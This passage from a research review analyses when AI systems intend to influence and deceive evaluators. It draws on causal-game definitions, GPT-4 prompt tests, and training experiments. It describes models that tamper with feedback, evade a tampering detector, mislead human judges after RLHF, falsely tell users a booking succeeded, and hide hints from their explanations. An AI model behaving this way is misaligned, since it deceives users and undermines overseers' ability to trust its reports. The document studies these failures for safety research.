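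The match is useful for ruling out both an incentive and an intention to influence the verdict. A model that understands the arrangement correctly can have neither if the designer removes every path from the explanation through the verdict to the reward.

But a path only makes an incentive and an intention possible, and a model can have one without the other. An effect is intended only if it is part of the reason for choosing the policy. The recommender described earlier has an instrumental control incentive on its user's irritation, although the irritation loses it a click. It doesn't intend the irritation, because if apolitical posts were guaranteed to irritate the user as well, they would become a worse choice.

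Intention also depends on the policy the agent follows. In the worked example, the graph is the same whether the evaluator checks one explanation in five or one in two. When the hint was the cause, a reward-maximising model that can't see the evidence makes a false claim at the lower rate, intending to get a favourable verdict. At the higher rate, it admits to the hint, intending to avoid being caught.

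Intention also depends on the agent's own causal model. A language model that doesn't know its explanation affects its score can't intend to influence the score, however strong the real incentive is. Conversely, if the evaluator ignores explanations, the true graph has no arrow from explanation to verdict and so no incentive, but a model that wrongly believes explanations affect the verdict could still give a false one to win a good verdict. The graphical test for intention is therefore sound only when applied to the agent's own causal graph, which may differ from the one the analyst drew.

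### Inferring intention from behaviour

Because the causal model inside a language model is hard to inspect, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. They represent a system as a *policy oracle*, which takes any intervention on the environment and returns the policy the system would follow under that intervention. The system *behaviourally* intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the analyst guarantees that outcome. The earlier requirements of minimal sets and settings still apply, but the analyst no longer needs to know the system's utility function.

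This agrees with the original definition under two assumptions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it finds a policy with the highest expected utility under every possible intervention, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when doing so earns strictly more. If the analyst guarantees exactly the outcomes that a policy already produces, that policy earns what it did before. A robustly optimal system that switches under this guarantee must therefore have found an alternative that is at least as good, which is what the original definition requires. The second assumption covers ties, where the system might otherwise keep its old policy even though it no longer had a reason to.

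Robust optimality is a very strong assumption. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that without it, almost anything that reacts to its surroundings could count as having intentions under the definition. They think attributing intentions to a system is more appropriate the better it fits the description of a rational agent.

The result also depends on whether the oracle represents a model that has finished training or a new model trained in the changed environment. Suppose training has left a model with a habit of claiming the merits. It may go on claiming them when a favourable verdict is guaranteed, in which case it has no behavioural intention to obtain the verdict. A new model trained with the guarantee might never acquire the habit. Testing the new model would then show what the training process selects for, which is close to an incentive, rather than what the original model is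 trying to do.

### Tests on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4

For their first demonstration, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues reinterpret earlier experiments with CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, it still carried on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its policy, so the agent did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was put in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

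The two agents were rewarded for the same thing. Their intentions differed because they trained in different environments, and the first agent could succeed in its environment without learning anything about coins. The first agent's result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own, because nobody checked every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin.

In the other demonstrations, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scenario, then changed the prompt to guarantee some outcome. They counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy.

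When a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

In another scenario, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user had mentioned an apple. In a variant, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 had to write out its reasoning. It steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". This fits the claim that the definition covers means as well as ends.

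A last example shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the mention of C-4 may have changed how GPT-4 balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, so that it was pursuing a different goal in the second conversation.

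These demonstrations use individual exchanges, so they don't measure how often GPT-4 behaves in each way. The C-4 problem is also general. An analyst can move a coin without saying anything to the agent, but usually has to tell a language model something to guarantee it an outcome, and the words may change what it believes or wants.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish *conditioned* deception, a learned or instinctive response to a cue, from *tactical* deception, which an agent carries out because of its effect on someone else's mind. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have a model of what its owner believes, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest observing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining,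 that suggests conditioning.

To tell the two kinds of dog apart, the intervention has to change what the owner believes. Guaranteeing the outcome isn't enough, because either kind might stop whining if the door were already open, which would show at most that it wanted to go out. For a model that explains itself, this means varying what the evaluator would conclude, not just telling the model that it will get full marks. Smith and colleagues recommend testing a model in many closely related scenarios of this kind, but warn that the results are hard to interpret without knowing how each context affects the model's beliefs.

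*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how to automate the search for such scenarios. The method calculates an "intention quotient" and a measure of the agent's agency from a record of what the agent did. If these are inconclusive, it generates batches of similar scenarios and repeats the calculation until there is enough evidence or it reaches a preset limit. More scenarios would help with chance variation, but not with a prompt that changes the model's goals every time.

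### Deception in three parts

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, combine intention with belief. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief here means the behavioural kind described earlier, which depends on how an agent acts and how it would have acted if it had known the truth.

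Their main example is a war game. S knows its own type, which is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S defends or retreats, then T sees this and decides whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S earns 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating, because T would attack. If S defends, T does best not to attack, because nine in ten defenders are strong.

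When S is weak, all three conditions hold. If T were never going to attack, a weak S could retreat and earn 3, so S defends to prevent an attack. T acts as though S were strong and would have attacked had it known S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so Ward, Toni and Belardinelli conclude that S does not believe it is strong.

Two further examples show what the conditions exclude. In one, a submarine honestly signals a minefield's location to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The first submarine intended to influence the other's course, but not to cause the mistaken one, so the intention condition fails. In the other, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 percent accurate sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intended the player to believe the false call but believed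 it too, and the third condition exists to exclude such mistakes.

### The false claim about the merits

The definition can now be applied to the model in the worked example that can access the real cause but can't see the evaluator's evidence. This and later applications to the same example are derivations, not published results.

Suppose the evaluator learns the real cause one time in five. When the hint caused the answer, claiming the merits earns 0.6 on average and admitting the hint earns 0.3. Now suppose an admission were guaranteed the favourable verdict in every case where the false claim would get it. Admitting the hint would then earn 1 in the four-fifths of cases where the evaluator doesn't learn the real cause and 0.3 in the rest, or 0.86 on average. That is more than the false claim earns, so the model made the false claim in order to get the favourable verdict. It didn't intend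 the "caught" verdict it gets in the remaining cases, because guaranteeing that verdict for an admission would make honesty less attractive.

The other conditions also hold when the evaluator has no evidence. The evaluator concludes that the merits caused the answer, and would have concluded otherwise if it had seen the real cause. The model makes the same claim whatever the cause, so by the same reasoning as in the war game, it doesn't believe the claim. The model therefore deceives the evaluator. When the evaluator has evidence, the model fails to deceive it, because the evaluator ends up with no false belief.

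Which favourable verdicts the model intends depends on the reference set. Compared with honesty, the model intends the verdict only when the hint was the cause, because an honest model would also have won it when the merits were the cause. If the comparison is instead with a policy of always crediting the hint, the model also intends the favourable verdicts it wins by telling the truth. Honesty is the more useful comparison for detecting deception, but the graph does not require it.

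The model can meet the 2023 definition without intending the evaluator to be wrong, because the definition requires only an intention to bring about the target's decision. The separate node for the evaluator's error had no path to the reward, so the model can't intend the error, just as the person at the lever could intend the collision without intending the death. This seems right, since a person who lies to get a job wants the employer to believe the lie but would be delighted if it were true.

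### Speakers with no belief on the matter

Like Carson's definition, the third condition applies to a speaker who has no belief either way, so it may count indifferent assertion as deception. Many false self-explanations could be indifferent in this way. One could object that such assertions are careless, and that calling them deception erases the difference between a model that hides its reasons and one that doesn't know them.

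The best reply is that the weaker wording is deliberate, and that the intention condition keeps it from covering too much. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the weaker wording. Evelyn's garden has a real rabbit that seldom comes out. Alyce wants to be sure that Evelyn thinks she is seeing a rabbit, so she adds a fake one. Evelyn phones to say that she is looking at a rabbit, and it is the fake. Alyce can't know which rabbit Evelyn has seen, so she doesn't believe that Evelyn is wrong, yet it is natural to say that Alyce has deceived her. Seana Shiffrin similarly holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification while agnostic about its truth. The philosopher James Mahon doubts that cases like Alyce's overturn the traditional requirement that the deceiver believe the statement to be false.

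The reply is even stronger for explanations. A model that says "I worked it out on the merits" implies that it knows how it reached its answer. If it doesn't know, the evaluator may form a false belief about the model's knowledge as well as about the cause. A speaker who isn't trying to influence anyone's conclusion still doesn't meet the definition, because it requires intention. Hiding reasons also remains different from not knowing them, since concealment requires access to the real cause and deception in this sense doesn't.

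This reply defends the wording of the third condition, but not the way Ward, Toni and Belardinelli test for it. In the war game, they infer that S does not believe it is strong from the fact that S would defend in either case. By the same reasoning, a *strong* S, who has observed its own strength, does not believe it is strong. This causes no error in the game, because T's belief about a strong S is true. But suppose someone has bribed the tennis umpire to call every ball in. The umpire sees a ball land, sincerely but wrongly believes it is in, and calls it in. Because the umpire would have made the same call anyway, the test implies that the umpire did not believe the ball was in, and so it wrongly classifies an honest mistake as deception.

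The same thing happens with a model that can see neither the real cause nor the evaluator's evidence. Its best policy is to claim every time that the merits were the cause. If the evaluator checks one time in five, the model would make that claim even if it could see that the hint was the cause. It therefore doesn't believe the claim, and it deceives the evaluator when the claim is false and goes unchecked. If the evaluator checks half the time, the model has the same information, but it would admit to the hint if it could see that the hint was the cause. It now acts as though it knew the merits were the cause, and it would have acted differently had it known otherwise. By the definition, it believes the claim and is merely mistaken when the claim is false.

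Ward, Toni and Belardinelli equate belief with *acceptance*, which is acting as though a proposition were certain, and can answer that they never meant to capture an inner state. They argue that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence each other, but concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs. An analyst who wants to know what the model takes to be true would do better to ask in a context where the model gains nothing from either answer. But Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt can alter a model's beliefs, so its answer in a neutral context may not match what it believed when the reward was at stake.

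## Training experiments on incentives and their removal

An influence diagram shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but a system might never try that behaviour during training, or might settle on a simpler one. To test the diagram's predictions, researchers have to train systems with the incentive and again after removing it.

### Two games with a safeguard

Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent in the war game, where a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak can defend in order to look strong. They fixed the opponent's policy to attack only if the agent retreated. Without a safeguard, the agent learned to defend every time, which deceives the opponent whenever the agent is weak. By the game's payoffs, always defending earns only slightly more on average than retreating when weak (2.9 versus 2.8).

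They then tried two safeguards. The first was a path-specific objective, which gives the agent no credit for reward it gains along a chosen path. They deleted the arrow from the agent's decision to the opponent's decision and trained the agent in the altered game. The agent could then earn only the payoff for the action that suits its type, so it learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

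The second safeguard, called shielding, checks the whole policy. Training starts from a policy that the designer knows to be safe. When the algorithm finds a policy with higher reward, it tests that policy against the three-part definition of deception in every possible setting of the game, and adopts it only if it finds no deception. Shielding also produced the honest policy.

The first safeguard led to honesty only because weak agents prefer to retreat. If they preferred to defend, the same training would teach them to defend every time, and the opponent would be no better informed than before. Deleting the arrow removes a reason to mislead, but what the agent does instead depends on its other rewards.

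In the second game, the agent has almost no other rewards. It sees the number 0, 1 or 2 and sends a message to a partner, who has to bet on that number. The agent earns something when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it would earn more if the partner bet on the next number up. Without a safeguard, the agent's best policy is to report the true number nine times in ten and the wrong one otherwise. The partner still does best by following the messages, because they are usually right.

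Shielding produced the best honest policy, reporting the true number every time. The agent with the path-specific objective learned nothing, because influencing the partner was its only source of reward. In this game, the path-specific objective left the partner worse off than deception did, because a partner with no information bets correctly a third of the time, while one who follows the deceptive agent bets correctly nine times in ten.

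A rewarded explanation is in the same position, because it affects the reward only through the evaluator's verdict. If a developer cuts that path, an honest explanation, a false one and a string of random words all earn the same reward. The model then has no incentive to mislead the evaluator, but it also has no incentive to inform the evaluator.

Shielding can separate them, but it requires much more information. Testing a policy for deception requires knowing whether its statement is true in each setting, which for a self-explanation means knowing the real cause of the answer. A developer may know the cause in training cases with planted hints, but an evaluator who always knew it would not need the explanation. The check also has the same weakness as the definition's test for belief, so a model could pass if it had no access to the real cause and always claimed to have chosen its answer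 on the merits.

Sahbane and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, and its best policies can be worked out by hand. Going through every setting might be infeasible in a realistic problem. Nobody knows whether shielding reliably reaches a good policy from a safe starting point.

### Path-specific objectives

The method of deleting arrows comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They designed it for parts of the world they call *delicate*, meaning it is hard to say what the reward for them should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. One example is a person's political beliefs. The method removes the agent's incentive to influence those beliefs at all, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

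The designer first chooses a default action and works out what value the delicate variable Z would have had if the agent had taken it. The agent's actual action a then earns the reward it would have produced with Z at that default value:

U_{a, Z_ā},

where ā is the default action. The agent's effect on Z no longer changes its reward. In the diagram, this cuts the arrows into Z from the action and from anything the action affects. No path then runs from the decision through Z to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

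In one demonstration, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but it is blocked by a person, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained as though the person always stayed on the path takes the long way. But the experimenters make it act randomly one time in ten, and if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. The method therefore doesn't stop an agent from benefiting from a change it had no incentive to cause. A model trained this way might likewise take advantage of an evaluator who was already mistaken.

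The method also assumes that the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. This matters in the earlier example of political posts, which would get the most clicks even without those that come from making the user partisan. A system that gets no credit for those extra clicks therefore still shows the posts, and the user becomes just as partisan as before.

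Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. It did no meaningful harm to accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

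Removing the incentive is harder in practice outside a simulation. The designer needs a correct causal graph and some way to observe the delicate variable, which is difficult when that variable is a person's belief. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot determine the reward the agent should get, so the designer has to simulate it or make further assumptions.

### Reward functions the agent cannot influence

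Some agents learn their reward function while already acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

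They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier. A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. In the causal graph, this removes the arrow from the agent's history to the reward function.

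An experiment in a small grid world compared an ordinary learner with an uninfluenceable one. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided asking them, remained officially undecided, and went for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 but earned −0.1 by the correct standard, while the uninfluenceable learner earned 0.9.

A counterfactual can make any such learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing this if it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written if nobody had switched it on. However, this makes the process less flexible. A process that people can correct while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including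 what counts as "asking" a "parent".

Stopping the model from changing the evaluator's standards is not enough for explanations, because the standards were fixed in the worked example and a false claim could still earn more than an honest one. The envelope suggests a more useful design, though it is derived from the worked example and is not a published result. The evaluator decides what caused the answer from its own evidence, before reading the explanation, and the reward depends on whether the explanation agrees. The explanation can't influence that judgement but does affect the reward, so the model can still earn something by informing the evaluator.

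Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 if its explanation matches the evaluator's conclusion and 0 if it doesn't, and the evaluator assumes the answer was chosen on the merits when it has no evidence otherwise. If the hint was the cause, crediting it has an expected reward of *a*, the probability that the evaluator finds the real cause, and claiming the merits has an expected reward of 1 − *a*. The false claim therefore has the higher expected reward when the evaluator finds the cause less than half the time.

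A small change fixes this by giving every explanation the same score when the evaluator has no evidence. The honest explanation then scores *a* more than the false one, so honesty is the best policy at any rate of checking above zero. If the model can see whether the evaluator has evidence, it has no incentive either to lie or to be honest in the unchecked cases. The design doesn't help if the model has no access to the real cause. Such a model would cite the merits every time because that is usually right. The design also assumes that the evidence is accurate and that the model can't tamper with it.

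### Decoupled feedback

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a third approach, which separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer. In the influence diagram, this removes the arrow from an action to the feedback that reinforces it.

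Suppose useful work deserves a score of 1, and pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 10 to any score the agent receives. In ordinary training, pressing the button scores 10 and work scores 1, so training favours the button. Now suppose the agent presses the button half the time, but chooses which action to ask about independently of whether it presses. Questions about work then receive an average score of 6 and questions about the button receive 5, so training favours work.

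The general argument concerns the average training update. Let s be the situation, k the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) the supervisor's true approval, and c the amount that tampering adds. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the average update is

𝔼[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = 𝔼[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)].

The term with c disappears because c doesn't depend on k, and ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely, averages to zero when k is sampled from the policy.

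Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can change its score by moving them. An agent with ordinary rewards tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected very few apples. Agents that maximised immediate approval, without decoupling, tampered in 18 or 26 percent, depending on the algorithm. Decoupling reduced these rates to 6 and 12 percent. Even an agent whose feedback was out of reach disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, so some of the remaining tampering is probably accidental. Each figure is an average over two training runs.

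They also tried to detect and penalise tampering. Their detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and ended up tampering in 84 percent of episodes. In the worked example, the probability that the evaluator catches a false claim was fixed, but this result suggests that training can lower it.

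The proof for decoupling assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every question. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and point out that it fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score specifically for questions about those same actions. A misleading explanation is usually of this kind, because the evaluator has to read an explanation to score it and is misled by the text it is scoring. Decoupling could help against an explanation that made the evaluator more generous towards everything, but not against one that made the evaluator misjudge whether that explanation was true. Decoupling also requires supervisors to judge actions whose results they never see.

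| Method | Edge it cuts | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Action → delicate variable | Side effects on the variable are harmless; the causal graph is right | All reward for influencing the variable, including by informing |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning | Agent's history → reward function | The designers can define in advance which facts fix the reward | Human correction while the agent runs |
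| Decoupled feedback | Action taken → feedback that reinforces it | Tampering affects every question equally | Supervisors must judge actions they don't see carried out |

### Training on people's approval

Those experiments used agents in small artificial worlds. Two studies from 2024 instead trained language models on approval from evaluators who could be wrong. Their designs are still instructive, but the models were small and are now well out of date, so the rates below are weak evidence about current systems.

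*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used people as the final judges. A 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. Training rewarded outputs that scored highly on a reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another had learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and paid them more for correct decisions.

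In a second task, another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
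| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the model's outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

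In the most informative control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for outputs that were actually correct. Correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people much less often. This is the closest the study comes to removing the incentive, because the reward no longer depended on an imitation of human judgement. Developers can use such a reward only where the right answer is available.

Both the original and the trained model invented evidence for wrong answers. The trained model did so more persuasively, with plausible statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass tests that the evaluators wrote themselves and that were not used in training.

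These arguments defend an answer and aren't presented as reports of how the model reached it, so the study tests the arrow from explanation to verdict but not the model's access to the real cause of its answer. The study also doesn't show that the model knew its answers were wrong. A detector that reads a model's internal activations had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did hardly better than guessing on the researchers' own model. Perhaps nothing inside the model marked its errors as errors, or perhaps the detector measured the wrong thing.

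Williams and Carroll repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One of their four settings closely resembles the case of an explanation that nobody can check. A user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give the model a bad rating when it admits the error.

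The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, or kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings, even though the method explored only by random sampling and the starting model rarely behaved badly in most of them. Training on flawed approval can therefore produce a misleading strategy without much exploration. But the researchers chose settings where they expected this to happen, so the experiment doesn't show how common such strategies would be with ordinary users.

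Two attempted remedies left the reward for misleading in place, and neither worked reliably. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and Carroll also gave the trained models a private space to reason before replying. Some of the reasoning looked like a plan to manipulate the user. More often, it justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded, which Williams and Carroll call motivated reasoning, even though training had never scored the reasoning itself. We would expect this if reward had shaped a habit and the model confabulated reasons for it. A model can therefore pursue a rewarded strategy without writing anything that looks like an intention to deceive.

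### Rewarding a measure of faithful reasoning

If rewarding approval teaches models to be convincing, an obvious alternative is to reward faithfulness. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer. Some remove part of the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, while others insert a mistake and check whether the answer reflects the mistake. The rationale is that if the reasoning matters, damaging it should affect the answer.

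Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, used measures like these as extra rewards when training Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, on logic puzzles and number games. When only correct answers were rewarded, the model's reasoning averaged 1,890 tokens (words or parts of words). Under two rewards based on removing text, the averages were 350 and 316, and only about three in ten pieces of reasoning explicitly derived the final answer. This is probably because an answer with little support is closer to a guess, which changes easily when some of the text is removed.

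The reward based on inserted mistakes, by contrast, lowered the share of reasoning with signs of self-correction, such as "wait" or "actually", from 18 to 12 percent. On a number puzzle, it lowered the share of steps that tried out a calculation from 80 to 31 percent. A model that notices and repairs an inserted mistake keeps its answer, so it loses reward for doing something useful.

In the influence diagram, the measure is a new variable, M, on a path from the reasoning to the reward. M has positive value of control, and there can be an instrumental control incentive on it. Training favours anything that raises M, and making the reasoning faithful is only one way to do that. The same applies to any score developers attach to a model's reasoning, since the text can change to raise the score while the process behind the answer stays the same.

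Rewarding one measure of faithfulness made the model less faithful by another, which shows how much M can differ from what the designers wanted. When a planted hint changed its answer, the original model acknowledged the hint in 20.2 percent of cases. After training on the earlier measures, the rate was between 4.8 and 16.1 percent.

Yu and colleagues propose a measure that shuffles the order of a response's steps without changing their content. A response scores well if the shuffling makes its answer less probable. Using this measure as the reward avoided most of the damage. The model wrote 1,762 tokens on average, solved more unfamiliar puzzles than under any of the other rewards, and acknowledged hints in 34 percent of cases.

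But the score comes from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it measures how much the text's order matters to that copy. This may not reflect how the trained model reached its answer. A model could in principle learn to write steps that make sense only in sequence, whether or not it relied on them.

The new reward also made the model less willing to decline questions that have no answer, and raised its sycophancy score, averaged over the four kinds of hint, from 0.106 to 0.218. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is also more easily swayed by what appears in it. If the sycophancy score is roughly the rate at which hints changed the model's answers, the share of all answers that followed a hint without acknowledging it rose from about 8 to 14 percent. The model acknowledged a larger fraction of the hints it followed, but this didn't offset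 the increase in how many it followed.

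## Studies of how language models explain their own answers

Researchers normally can't check a language model's explanation of its own answer, because they don't know what caused the answer. To introduce a known cause, they add a hint to the question. They confirm that the hint changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

Most experiments establish only that an explanation leaves out the hint, though this is often taken as a sign of concealment. They don't show that the model had usable access to the real cause of its answer, or that the omission depended on what the evaluator would conclude.

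### Explanations that leave out a known cause

Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the expert's opinion gives unusually clean evidence of omission. Each model answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions both with and without the sentence about the expert. The run without the sentence was necessary because even then the models chose the wrong option it named about 22 percent of the time. The model then had to continue the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because".

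Eftekharizadeh checked the low rates of crediting the expert by reading every explanation that a keyword search had flagged and screening the rest for missed mentions. The screening found eight among 8,464 explanations, too few to explain the low rates. In seven of the eight, a 48-token limit had cut the text off just before the word for the expert, so longer explanations might have credited the expert somewhat more often.

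Qwen3-8B had the highest rate of mentioning the expert, at 6.4 percent, but even that figure overstates how often it disclosed a hint it had followed. The rate includes cases where Qwen3-8B had resisted the hint and was still asked to justify the option the expert had named. It mentioned the expert 16.7 percent of the time in those cases, but only 3.1 percent of the time when it had followed the hint.

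A planted hint is an artificial cause contained in a single sentence. Eftekharizadeh warns that a bias acquired in training may be weaker and spread across more of the model, so results from planted hints may not apply to it.

### Whether the explanation draws on the cause

The omission could mean that the model had no access to the hint's influence, or that it had access but didn't mention the influence. Eftekharizadeh looked for access in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In each of three tests, the result looked like evidence of access until Eftekharizadeh applied a control.

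*Attribution* replaces a model's internal components one at a time to see whether a few of them account for most of the hint's effect. In pilot work on a different kind of hint, this worked well for the answer. Of 476 components, 24 recovered 91 percent of the effect, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kinds. For the explanation, the ratio was 1.85 on the relevant sample, below the preset minimum of 2, and the signal was too weak to interpret.

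*Transport* copies activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explains. This moved the model's predictions for the start of its explanation by 0.194, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of what information about the hint they contained.

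In the main test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a *direction* in the activations that indicates which option the expert named. It was easy to find, and explained 94 to 97 percent of the variation in new cases in the three main models. Eftekharizadeh then erased the activations' component along this direction, or replaced it with the component for a different option. If the explanation uses this information, its opening should change as if the hint itself had changed.

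- In Qwen3-1.7B, there was no measurable effect.
- In Qwen3-8B, the largest reliable effect was about 0.01 percent of the effect of changing the hint.
- In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.28 percent, clearly more than a random direction produced. But a direction fitted in the same way to *scrambled* labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect, and the standard allowed less than half.
- Llama-3.2-1B, added later, met the standard when the component was replaced, with an effect of about 0.05 percent. However, the edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random one's, which could explain the difference.

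Eftekharizadeh concludes that access is "not established", which is a weaker claim than that it is absent. The interventions were simple edits at particular places, so they would miss a pathway that runs elsewhere or needs coordinated changes. Even a clear pass would have been ambiguous, because changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer. A pass also would not have shown access to the real cause, since a model can use a hint without registering that it did.

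Studies of introspection ask more generally whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews the better-controlled ones. Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models given the same prompts. This suggests privileged access, but a model could predict its behaviour without representing its own reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues asked models to report quantitative features of how they make decisions. Their design controls well for what an outsider could work out, but it tests reports of stable traits, not of the computation behind a single answer.

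Training seems to help models gain privileged access to their own computations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports evidence of such access across three types of question in models trained to match the results of interpretability methods. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also reports success with fine-tuning, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. An analyst therefore has no good reason to assume the link C→E for a model that hasn't had this kind of training, but can't rule it out.

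Some explanations are clearly confabulated. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model's final answer can be read from its activations before it writes any reasoning. When the experimenters pushed the activations towards a wrong answer, the model often wrote reasoning to match, sometimes using false premises and sometimes true premises that didn't support the answer. The model's reasoning didn't mention the edit to its activations, which was the real cause of the answer.

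### Asking the model afterwards

An easier way to test for access is to ask the model whether it noticed the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 11 models available in December 2025, which reasoned step by step through exam questions containing a hint towards a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials under ordinary instructions, but said they had noticed it in 99.4 percent when asked directly afterwards. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them.

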